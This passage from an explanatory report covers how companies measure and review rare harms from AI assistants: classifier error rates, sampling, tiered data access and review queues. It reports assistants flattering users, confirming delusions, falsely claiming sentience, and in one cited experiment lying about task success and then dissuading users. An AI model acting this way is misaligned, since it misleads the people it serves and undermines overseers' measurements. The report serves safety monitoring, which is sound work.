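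The rates also varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%). The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so an overall average hides much of the risk in personal ones.

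### Users liked many of these conversations

To study approval, the researchers ran the same classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when the user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, probably because the signs of this often included regret. But it stayed above average for actualised reality distortion, where users had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them.

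Approval like this could teach an assistant to manipulate people. But people who leave ratings may not be typical, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

The researchers therefore also tested a *preference model*, which scores replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies the model scored highest did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. So this preference model did not reward the behaviour as strongly as users' ratings would suggest, but did not reliably discourage it.

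Moderate and severe potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this reflected a change in the assistant, in the people leaving ratings, or in what those people were willing to discuss.

### How accurate were the labels?

A human rater labelled 50 conversations on the seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare with Opus's. The two matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time.

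The second figure is a lenient test for a count of severe cases, because a rating of "severe" counts as a match even when the human chose "moderate". Moderate reality distortion potential was about five times as common as severe. If Opus had rated one in ten of the moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the reported 0.076%.

The screening model also missed some cases, removing 12% of the conversations that Opus would have labelled moderate or severe on at least one scale in a test on 5,000 rated conversations. This share may have been higher or lower in the main study, where the mix of conversations was different. The model removed 93% of all conversations in the main sample, compared with 78% in the test.

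Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The difference between topics is more reliable than any single rate, because false labels that are equally common in every topic cannot explain why the rate for relationships was at least eight times the rate for software.

### Detail that the clusters still hide

The researchers grouped about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 clusters, an average of about 55 each. Clusters for the other two forms averaged about 56 conversations each.

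Labelling the conversations first makes rare patterns easier to find. Suppose that in 30 of the 1.5 million conversations, the assistant agreed that a relative was poisoning the user. These cases are 1 in 50,000 of the whole sample but 1 in 240 of the 7,200 that the software grouped. If the software put all 30 in the same cluster, they could make up more than half of an average cluster, and its description would probably mention them. A pattern with five cases would make up less than a tenth of such a cluster, and the description would probably leave it out.

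This also affects the study's finding that the assistant rarely made things up outright. To estimate how common each mechanism was, the researchers had a model read the cluster descriptions, then counted every conversation in a cluster under each mechanism its description mentioned. If the assistant had invented facts in five conversations in every cluster but no description mentioned it, the estimate would have been zero.

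### One conversation at a time

For privacy reasons, the researchers didn't link conversations by the same person, so they can't say how many people the 0.076% represents. A thousand severe conversations might come from a thousand people or from fifty people who had twenty each.

The restriction also hides harm that builds up across conversations. The man who suspects his neighbours might have 30 short conversations, with the assistant agreeing a little too much in each. A classifier could rate every one of them "mild", and the study would have no record that they belonged to the same person. If he later realised that the assistant had misled him, he would probably not return to the original conversation to say so. The researchers therefore regard their figures for actualised harm as a likely lower bound.

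*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that repetition is worth measuring. The Microsoft team built classifiers for eight behaviours by an assistant, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human relationships. They argue that one such reply may be harmless but a run of them is more worrying. They examined 705 conversations from a collection of chats with delusional content. For the seven behaviours common enough to measure, a reply was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to show the behaviour when it followed a reply flagged for it.

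That analysis tracked replies within each conversation. To track them across a person's conversations, a company would need to link its labels to accounts. It could discard the text and keep only the labels, but even a list of accounts that often receive such replies would be sensitive. Anthropic has said that studying disempowerment at the user level could help it build safeguards against sustained patterns.

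### OpenAI's estimates count something else

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for both weekly users and messages:

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent* | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*\*The figure for users covers explicit signs only. The figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.*

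The two columns differ because a user is counted if even one of their messages shows signs of a problem, though their other messages may show none. If people with signs of psychosis or mania sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would show those signs.

The closeness of OpenAI's 0.07% to the Claude study's 0.076% is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI's is the share of users who showed symptoms over a week, while the Claude study's is the share of conversations in which the assistant might have distorted someone's beliefs. An assistant may reply carefully to a person with psychosis and mislead someone without it.

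OpenAI's percentages still represent many people. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users for the same month, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people and 0.15% about 1.2 million. Estimating how many of them ChatGPT harmed would also require knowing how often it replied badly. OpenAI says that an update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80%, depending on the subject, but does not give the rate before or after. Clinicians who judged such replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time, which limits the accuracy anyone can demonstrate for a classifier trained or tested on their judgements.

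Newer figures use still other denominators. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis. This percentage covers only patients already identified as cases, so it suggests who may be most at risk but doesn't measure how common the problem is among users.

### Why most flags can be false

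A classifier's *recall* is the share of true cases it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct.

Suppose a classifier in the running example has 90% recall and 99% specificity. It flags 18 of the 20 true cases, but it also flags about 10,000 (1%) of the other 999,980 conversations. Only one flag in 557 is correct, even though the classifier labels 99% of conversations correctly. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

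A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first. With the same accuracy, it keeps about 16 of the 18 true cases and only 100 of the 10,000 false ones:

| Checks passed | True cases | False cases | Precision | Estimated cases after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 ± 220 |
| Two | 16 | 100 | 14% | 20 ± 26 |
| Three | 15 | 1 | 94% | 20 ± 11 |

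The last column uses a standard correction for classifier errors. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe its use at Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules:

true rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

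The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags, which is 1% after one check in this example. The correction gives the right answer on average, but the number of false flags varies by about 200 from sample to sample, far more than the 18 true flags. The ranges in the table also assume that the company knows its error rates exactly. If the false-positive rate were 1.01% instead of 1%, there would be 100 extra false flags, and the company would estimate about 130 cases instead of 20.

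For rare harms, false positives therefore matter much more than missed cases. Missing 10% of cases makes the count 10% too low. But Dobi and colleagues point out that when one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. The harm in the running example is rarer still, so half the flags would be wrong even if the classifier flagged only one in about 55,000 harmless conversations.

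### Two checks are rarely independent

The figure of 116 flags after two checks is a best case. Two language models may both misclassify a horror story as a user's real fears, and adding a third model would not help much. If one in ten of the first 10,000 false flags came from conversations that every model misclassifies, the second check would leave about 1,100 false flags instead of 100.

Akpinar and colleagues tested a two-stage system. A low-compute classifier flagged replies, a large language model judged those replies, and the system counted only the ones both had flagged. On test data with human labels, it had a precision of 86% and a recall of 76%. On ordinary chatbot traffic, it needed 97% fewer calls to the large model than judging every reply would have.

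On two sets of real conversations, the researchers checked flags by hand to compare the cheap classifier with the two-stage system:

| Source of conversations | Precision, cheap classifier | Precision, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Public examples from chats with delusional content | 66% | 97% |
| Replika, a companion chatbot | 38% | 76% |

The second stage reduced false flags per true flag about 15-fold on the first set and fivefold on the second, although the Replika figures come from only 100 flags. In the running example, an independent second check would reduce that ratio 90-fold. With the smaller reductions Akpinar and colleagues found, it would leave roughly 600 to 1,700 false flags alongside the 16 true ones.

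Role-play may have caused some of the trouble. The large model flagged over a quarter of Replika's replies for claiming a physical body, and 77% of those contained stage directions, such as a hug written between asterisks. The researchers had excluded role-play from their training data and could not say whether the model was right to take these lines literally.

A further check by human readers could catch errors that the models share, and even 1,700 flags are far fewer than a million conversations.

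### What a count of zero means

Sharma and colleagues found no actualised value judgement distortion in 1.5 million conversations. By the *rule of three*, if a random sample of n conversations contains no cases, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the chance of finding nothing. If the true rate is p, a sample of n conversations contains no cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. For 1.5 million conversations,

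3 / 1,500,000 = 2 per million.

A harm that never appeared in the study could therefore still occur 200 times a day in an assistant with 100 million daily conversations.

This limit assumes that the classifier would have caught every case. At 50% recall, the limit would be 400 a day, and at 10% it would be 2,000, the rate in the running example. Nobody knows the recall for this harm. The researchers could not find a real example to test the classifier on during development, and it detects the harm only when users reveal it in the same conversation. It evidently flagged some cases in the separate set of rated conversations, since the study reports how users rated them.

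Even so, finding no cases with a good classifier is more informative than finding no cluster. With a minimum cluster size of 50, a pattern would have to occur about 4,100 times a day for a sample of 1.5 million to reliably contain enough cases, even with perfect grouping. With a classifier that had perfect recall, the pattern would have to occur only about one-twentieth as often to be reliably detected.

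### Taking more of the sample from risky topics

If a company knows which kinds of conversations are most likely to contain a harm, it can study more of them. In *stratified sampling*, analysts divide the traffic into groups, choose how many conversations to take from each, and weight the results by each group's share of the traffic.

Suppose that 8% of the assistant's conversations are about relationships and similar personal matters, and that these contain 80% of the manipulation cases. The first figure is realistic. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarises a New York Times report that nearly half of those chats concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, which would be about 7% of all conversations. The second figure is invented. The company could draw its million conversations at random, or take half of them from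 the personal group:

| | Random sample | Half from personal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Personal conversations | 80,000 | 500,000 |
| Cases among them | 16 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 920,000 | 500,000 |
| Cases among them | 4 | 2 |
| Estimated cases per million (95% range) | 20 ± 9 | 20 ± 6 |

*The ranges assume perfect labels.*

In the second sample, the rate among personal conversations is 100 in 500,000, or 200 per million. Personal conversations are 8% of traffic, so they contribute 16 cases per million conversations overall, and the other topics add about 4. The estimate is still 20 per million, but it is as precise as one from a random sample twice the size.

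The larger number of cases may be more useful than the extra precision. The sample now contains about 102 cases instead of 20, enough to pass a minimum cluster size of 50 if the software grouped them together. The classifier's flags would also be correct more often because the harm is more common among the personal conversations, about one in 57 compared with one in 557 in the random sample.

Pinterest's system takes this further by giving each item its own chance of selection, which rises with a risk score from another model. The score affects only the sampling, and a language model then labels each selected item separately. Dobi and colleagues keep every item's chance above zero so the sample can still include violations the risk model misses. They also warn against relying too heavily on the scores, because a few items with very large weights can dominate the estimate. *Label-Efficient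 Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that this approach works well for rare errors when the scores are reliable, while sampling by group is more robust when the groups reflect real differences.

The same methods can help measure recall, which is difficult because missed cases are hidden among the conversations that the classifier did not flag. In the running example, the classifier misses two cases among about 990,000 unflagged conversations. Someone who checked 10,000 of these at random would have a 2% chance of finding at least one. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes stratified sampling to measure recall, because checking random posts could be a disproportionate burden for companies that have to report it.

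Stratified sampling reduces privacy. In this example, it makes each personal conversation more than six times as likely to enter the sample, and these are the conversations people would most want to keep private. It also weakens the protection that random sampling gives these conversations against an attacker who uses fake conversations.

### Harms that nobody has defined

A classifier counts only what its designers have described, so its count can fall when a model changes tactics without behaving any better. In the 2024 experiment with simulated users, a classifier for false claims of success would have shown a decline when the booking assistant stopped lying and started talking users out of booking.

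Companies also add categories late. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that their own tests show how well they can detect eight behaviours, but not whether those eight cover the ways an assistant can cause psychological harm. They chose the behaviours partly because each can be identified from a single reply, which excludes tactics that take weeks.

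Researchers have to study conversations closely before they can define a new harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) develops 28 categories, including chatbots' claims to be sentient, and applies them to 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. That figure doesn't measure how common such claims are among ordinary users, but other researchers can now build a classifier to count them.

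Clustering can also suggest new categories. Sharma and colleagues had a model summarise how conversations affected users' control over their lives, then used clusters of those summaries to help define their scales. Later, when they grouped the conversations flagged for treating the assistant as an authority, they found that some users had instead made the assistant call *them* "Master". They hadn't planned to measure this, and found it only because the classifier had flagged those conversations by mistake. If a new kind of manipulation looked nothing like the existing categories, the screening model might remove it before the classifier or the clustering could detect it.

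## Giving different people different levels of access

Analysts usually need more detail than a company would publish to describe a new harm well enough to count it. Under *tiered access*, different groups see the same data at different levels of detail. The public might see only broad totals, while a few employees can trace a pattern to the accounts behind it. The company can keep a high minimum cluster size for most readers and a low one, or none, for the people who look for harm.

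Anthropic's rules for Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, amount to four tiers:

| Tier | Who enters | Minimum cluster size | Link to accounts | What may leave | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Yes | No | No restriction | Outside auditors, for the 2026 pilot |
| Outside researchers | Three groups in 2026 | Yes | No | Their results and conclusions | Anthropic's legal, privacy and research staff |
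| Company researchers | Anthropic's research staff | Yes | No | Cluster descriptions and sizes | An automated audit, then legal and privacy staff |
| Safety staff | A small authorised group | None | Yes | Action against accounts, general findings | Anthropic, through its access controls |

The threat model Anthropic published with the pilot leaves out the company's internal use of the tool, so the outside privacy audit did not examine the tier with the most detail.

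### Clio's safety runs

In research runs, Clio processes conversations in a closed environment, and only the clusters leave it. Safety runs drop both the minimums and the automated privacy audit, because staff can't act against an abusive account without identifying it. Tamkin and colleagues describe a feature called "traces" that lets authorised employees open example conversations from a cluster. Safety runs also cover some traffic from developers who build their own software on Claude, which the published research leaves out.

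Staff used this access to deal with the search-engine spam, explicit role-play and resold access that Clio found in 2024. In the spam case, no single request for keywords broke Anthropic's rules. Clio revealed the abuse by grouping requests on the same topic from many accounts, and staff then investigated and removed the accounts. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single instance of explicit role-play, but the role-play accounts that Clio found were coordinated, so Anthropic removed them.

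These were all abuses by users, not harms to them. They are also weak evidence that dropping the minimum helps to find small patterns. Tamkin and colleagues describe the keyword and role-play clusters as large and spread over many accounts, so both would probably have passed a minimum anyway. In those cases, staff needed the link to accounts.

Clio's monitoring of the 2024 US elections is a better template for finding a rare harm. A Claude model first picked out conversations that related, even loosely, to US politics or voting. Clio grouped these into clusters, and safety staff read the descriptions. When a cluster looked suspicious, they ran Clio again on a narrower set, read a limited number of conversations and removed accounts if necessary. Most of the activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. A company could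 follow the same steps but start with a different question, such as whether the assistant encouraged the user to distrust a doctor or relative.

For 500,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues also compared each cluster's average concern score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements revealed errors in the classifiers. They wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

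This comparison can reveal a gap only if at least one of the measures detects the harm. The scale for concern runs from a friendly chat about books to explicit threats of violence, and it does not measure what the assistant did to the user. A calm conversation in which an assistant assures a man that his neighbours are spying on him might score low on both measures.

The rules on who may read conversations raise a similar problem. Tamkin and colleagues explain that a small number of employees may see them for limited purposes "such as enforcing our Usage Policy or auditing safety infrastructure". A manipulated user has usually not broken any policy. The purposes listed are only examples, so others may be allowed, but a company that wants its safety staff to look for harm done by the assistant should name that purpose. Otherwise, the employees with enough access to find the harm may not be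 instructed or permitted to look for it.

### The 2026 pilot

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with three outside partners, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, which it chose for their expertise and because it already knew and trusted them. Anthropic limited its right to review their work to four subjects: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The partners could publish findings that embarrassed the company.

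The outside groups could not run the tool themselves. Each group first tried its questions on WildChat, where it could compare the answers with the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version. Anthropic then ran the analysis, and its staff read every cluster description before handing over the results. The Stanford and Oxford groups studied conversations from Claude's consumer app. METR studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from users who had let the company train on their data.

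*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Stanford group, is the fullest published account of what a partner received. The group analysed 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May, asking 17 questions about things like the stakes of a task, how much control the user kept and what went wrong. It received the results as 891 clusters, each with a size, a description and a breakdown of the answers to the other questions. The group found that people led the work in 72% of conversations and that about half of conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding. It acknowledges that it cannot use data at this level to examine how individual conversations develop.

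Anthropic also published the exact outputs that the partners received, so the outside researchers in the pilot saw no more detail than the public can see now. The partners did get to choose the questions, which is valuable but does not help much with a harm too rare to pass the minimum.

The partners also had fewer chances to correct a bad question. Anthropic says its own researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews would have made this impractical for the partners. Even with one main run per group, Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Someone looking for an unfamiliar harm would probably need several attempts, because people often learn from the first results what they should have asked.

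### Secure settings elsewhere

OpenAI has used a different arrangement for its economic research. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic and purpose. The team of company staff and academics saw only the labels on about 1.1 million conversations, according to HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*. To study users' jobs and other characteristics, they used a *data clean room*, in which an outside vendor held the data and the researchers could run only queries approved in advance. According to United Nations University, the system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

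A clean room lets researchers combine information about people with labels from their conversations without seeing any individual's information or labels. They could use it to find out whether an assistant flatters people in some occupations more than in others. But if each result must cover at least 100 users, the clean room would not return a result for a smaller group of harmed users, so researchers could not find out what those users had in common.

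Microsoft also controls what leaves its secure setting. Researchers working on *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of its workplace assistant, could take out only anonymised aggregate figures, such as the percentage of requests of each type, and only after the company had reviewed them for privacy. The study excluded educational institutions, so it could not have shown harm to students.

Official statistics provide an older model that gives researchers more detail. Britain's Office for National Statistics has let approved researchers work with individual records since the early 2000s. Its rules follow the *Five Safes* framework, which covers people, projects, settings, data and outputs. Researchers complete training and propose a project that serves the public. They then work with records without names, in a secure system from which they cannot copy anything. Before a table or chart leaves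 the system, trained staff check that nobody could use it to identify a person. A common rule of thumb is that each figure should cover at least ten people.

The main difference is when the minimum applies. In Anthropic's research runs, analysts never see a group below the minimum, while analysts in a statistical office can see such a group but can't take out results that would expose it. A researcher with the second kind of access could discover that an assistant had told 20 people to stop seeing their doctors, and could publish the number and the general pattern without describing any of the 20.

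But conversations are harder to protect than most official records, because identifying details appear throughout them, not just in name and address columns that a statistical office can delete. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of chat histories from four countries that shares its title with the OpenAI paper, removes names on participants' own devices. Its researchers warn that no automatic method reliably removes the life events, workplaces and other people that participants describe. They plan to give other academics only a defined subset of the data, under an agreement that forbids attempts to identify anyone.

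### What each tier would see in the running example

The manipulation pattern occurs in 1 in 50,000 conversations. The table uses the real studies' sample sizes where possible, and an assumed minimum cluster size of 50 for the research tiers.

| Setting | Conversations | Expected cases | Minimum | What analysts could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published results or outside researchers, as in the pilot | 250,000 | 5 | 50 | No cluster |
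| Company researchers | 1 million | 20 | 50 | No cluster |
| Clean room like OpenAI's | 1.1 million | 22 | 100 users | No breakdown of who was affected |
| Statistical office model | 1 million | 20 | About 10, for outputs only | The individual cases, and a total they could publish |
| Safety staff | 1 million | 20 | None | A small cluster, and the accounts behind it |

Even without a minimum, rare cases can be absorbed into larger clusters, so safety staff's results still depend on how they search. They would do better to start with a classifier, as the election monitoring did. Suppose two successive checks leave 16 true cases and 1,700 false ones, the less favourable estimate from the previous section. With no minimum, staff could divide these into about 86 clusters of 20 conversations each and read every description in an afternoon. If the true cases had similar summaries, most of them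 could end up in one or two clusters. A researcher with a minimum of 50 would need larger clusters, which would mix the true cases with more false ones.

Linking conversations to accounts would also reveal repeated harm. In the earlier example of the woman urged to cut off her family, safety staff could see that all 300 conversations came from one account. None of the research tiers in the table would show this. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study and says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis if it supported research that followed people over time.

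### Purpose creep and insider misuse

A company that builds a detailed tier for safety may later use it for something else. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like Clio could threaten privacy or civil liberties. In 2024, they listed Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography as one of its safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic gave the Stanford group data that included 153 country clusters. Country totals expose very little about any one person, and Anthropic published them. But the safeguard lasted less than two years, which is a reason to put the limits of a more sensitive tier into a binding commitment.

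Information can also move from research to enforcement. When a research run reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company routinely passes the clusters to its Safeguards team. The clusters don't identify accounts, and Tamkin and colleagues say that the company takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. A search for manipulated users still needs a stricter rule, because some of these users may have committed a minor violation in the same conversation. A company that punished them for it would be using evidence that its product had harmed them to penalize them.

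An employee could also misuse the detailed tier. A list of users who are easy to manipulate would be valuable to a fraudster, and an employee might look up someone they know. Anthropic addresses this by restricting access, collecting only the data it needs and limiting how long it keeps it. The company already stores the conversations, so refusing to analyse them wouldn't remove the risk, but a tool that sorts them by vulnerability makes the most sensitive ones much easier to find.

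Part of the solution is to give safety staff less access than they have now. An analyst needs only a random code for each account to see that 300 conversations came from one person. The company needs to know who the person is only if it decides to contact her, and it could require a second employee to approve that step. Statistical offices separate names from records in much the same way.

Outside researchers pose less risk of this kind because they see no conversations and cannot run queries. *CLIOPATRA* raises the separate concern that researchers or their acquaintances could use their knowledge of a study's design to plant fake conversations.

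### Who chooses which harms to look for

Tiered access leaves the company in charge of the most detailed data, including any evidence against its own product. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo writes that researchers complain that AI companies release only the data they want others to see. One of them, Anka Reuel of Stanford, told her that "there is no independent source to corroborate it".

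Anthropic has published unflattering results, including its disempowerment study, which measured how often Claude might distort users' beliefs. The pilot also let outsiders set their own questions, but Anthropic selected the partners, reviewed their study designs for legal and privacy problems, and kept the final decision on which results to share. None of the three partner groups set out to measure manipulation, although the Oxford group's study of how people feel when Claude behaves in different ways comes close.

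A government could take part of this choice away from companies. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report from the US digital rights group CDT, proposes that companies publish summary statistics on uses in high-risk areas such as health care and education, after asking experts in those areas what to include. It suggests that governments add these statistics to companies' voluntary reporting commitments. A similar commitment could cover a few named harms caused by the assistant, but a company would still control the search for new ones.

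### What outsiders can verify

Outside access lets people check a company's conclusions against its published data. Anyone can now download the pilot's clusters and test whether the Stanford group's interpretation, or Anthropic's summary of it, is fair. Outsiders can sometimes check the labels too. METR had Claude estimate how long programming tasks would take without AI, compared the estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated.

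No such independent record exists for manipulation. Suppose an outside group asked a model whether the assistant had manipulated the user in each of 250,000 conversations, and the model wrongly answered yes for 1%. The category would easily pass the minimum, and the researchers would see a rate about 500 times too high. They could not find the mistake without reading some of the conversations. Testing the question on WildChat might not help, because a small sample could contain no true cases.

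Outsiders also can't fully check what a company has removed. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for violating its usage policies. Anthropic instead says that it shared most of the clusters describing misuse and withheld or edited only those that revealed how users got around its safeguards. These made up 1.9% of the clusters the Stanford group reviewed and 4.28% of conversations. The difference between the accounts may come from loose wording, and most manipulation is unlikely to be found among users' policy violations. But 4.28% of this sample is about 10,700 conversations, far more than the five that would fit the running example's pattern.

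The choice of sample can also hide harm. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* says that the public Signals data exclude deleted conversations and accounts that the company has banned or deactivated. There are good privacy reasons to respect deletions, but someone who realises that an assistant has misled them may well delete the conversation, and a count based on the remaining data would then be too low.

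Independent collections are outside the company's control but are much smaller. Guo describes one, the AI Observatory, which Reuel co-leads. It combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, all collected with users' consent. If cases occurred in 1 in 50,000 conversations, a random sample of that size would have only about a 39% chance of containing at least one.

An outside auditor could test the safety tier without seeing any real user's conversation. The auditor would write several dozen conversations in which an assistant manipulates someone, and a designated employee would mix them into a safety run without telling the analysts. The auditor would then count how many the analysts found. This would measure how well the company detects the kinds of manipulation the auditor invented, provided the analysts search as carefully on other days.

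## Reading flagged conversations

A classifier can flag a conversation, but someone usually has to read it to find out whether the assistant manipulated the user. In *targeted review*, people read flagged conversations under access controls. This exposes far fewer conversations than random reading would, and unlike a count, it can lead to help for a particular person. However, it also lets a stranger read some of the most private things people write.

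### What raises a flag

Most flags come from software. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time and blocklists for detecting child sexual abuse material, both used alongside human review. When a user seems to be planning to harm others, OpenAI also sends the conversation to a small team that is trained on its usage policies and can ban accounts.

Reviewers see only the kinds of harm their company has decided to flag. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so they did not see how many disturbing conversations there were.

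Users can also flag conversations by reporting what happened to them. These reports are valuable because they don't depend on a definition written in advance, but companies may not act on them. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the advocacy group CCDH posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful replies through OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. OpenAI didn't respond to 19 of the 20 reports. Someone may have read them, but a user in the same position would have no way of knowing.

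### How many readers the queue needs

In the running example, two independent checks leave 116 flags per million conversations, of which about 16 are true. At full traffic that is 11,600 flags a day, with about 1,600 true cases among them. Suppose a reader needs ten minutes for each conversation, including the time to record a decision, and can read for six hours a day:

11,600 × 10 minutes = about 1,930 hours, or 322 readers.

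Flags arrive seven days a week and readers work five, so the company needs about 450 staff, before allowing for holidays or second opinions. If the two checks share some of their errors, as they did in the tests by Akpinar and colleagues, the queue is much longer:

| Flags per million | Flags a day | Readers on duty | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 (independent checks) | 11,600 | 322 | 450 |
| 616 (some shared errors) | 61,600 | 1,710 | 2,400 |
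| 1,716 (more shared errors) | 171,600 | 4,770 | 6,670 |

Even the first row differs greatly from what is known about OpenAI's arrangements. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

A company that only wants to know how common the harm is can read a random sample of the queue. Eleven readers could get through 400 flags in a day. They would find about 55 true cases, or 14%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. At that rate, the whole queue would contain an estimated 1,600 true cases a day, plus or minus 400. Adding the roughly 380 cases a day that the classifiers miss brings the estimate to about 2,000.

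But the sample leaves 11,200 flags unread, and about 1,550 of those involve people the assistant did manipulate. Eleven readers can measure the harm in a day, but finding all the flagged people who were manipulated takes 322 readers every day.

### Which conversations to read first

Suppose the company's staff can read 1,000 flags a day and start with the oldest. The first day's flags take nearly 12 days to read. A conversation flagged at the end of the first day waits more than ten days for a reader, and one flagged a day later waits about three weeks. By then the user may have stopped taking a medicine or given away their savings.

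Starting with the conversations that look most serious and most certain makes more sense than reading at random. If half of the 1,000 highest-ranked flags were true, the staff would find 500 cases a day instead of 138. But if the ranking model scores a tactic as mild, conversations that use it stay at the bottom of the queue, and nobody reads the examples that would correct the model. To guard against this, the staff could draw 100 of the 1,000 conversations they read each day at random from all flags. Over 30 days, the staff could also use those 3,000 conversations to estimate the share of all flags that are true, to within about 1.2 percentage points.

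The queue should rank accounts as well as single conversations. Thirty mild flags on one account, such as that of the man who suspects his neighbours, are a better reason to read than one moderate flag on another. This ranking needs only a random code for each account.

### How much a reviewer sees

Showing readers a short excerpt exposes less of the user's conversation. If readers saw only the flagged reply and a few messages around it, and took two minutes instead of ten, 64 readers could clear the 11,600 flags each day. But they would make more mistakes. A reply that looks like confirmation of a delusion may be part of a horror story the user set up 50 messages earlier. An excerpt can also make an agreeable reply look harmless when it is the fortieth in a row.

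In the lawsuit brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI argues that the complaint quotes selected portions of his chats that need more context. The company has an interest in saying so, but excerpts chosen by a classifier also need more context.

A model could summarise the rest of the conversation for the reviewer. OpenAI already produces short safety summaries to give ChatGPT context from earlier conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual accuracy would matter more to a reviewer, who might act on an error. A reasonable compromise is to show the reviewer an excerpt and a summary first, and to let them open more of the conversation after recording a reason.

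### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks talking to ChatGPT. It persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could take down the internet, and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for nearly four years, later studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission and reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that they run to over one million words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 67 hours to read them.

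Adler instead applied some classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to study emotional wellbeing and had released to the public that March. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, gives the results for one sample of 200 messages:

| Label | Share of ChatGPT's messages |
|---|---|
| "Unwavering agreement" with the user | more than 85% |
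| Affirming the user's uniqueness | more than 90% |

At these rates, Brooks's account would have stood out in almost any queue that ranked accounts by how often the assistant's replies were flagged. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Adler as saying that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". But Adler ran the classifiers himself, months later, so OpenAI may not have had that signal at the time. Zeff could not establish whether the company was then applying any such tools to conversations, and Futurism noted that OpenAI had not said it was.

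Adler chose this case because journalists had already established that it was severe. It shows that the classifiers can recognise one extreme example, but a single case cannot show how many harmless conversations they would flag. Many ordinary replies agree with the user, and someone who wants help with a wedding speech may get almost nothing but agreement. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the assistant responds to people in distress.

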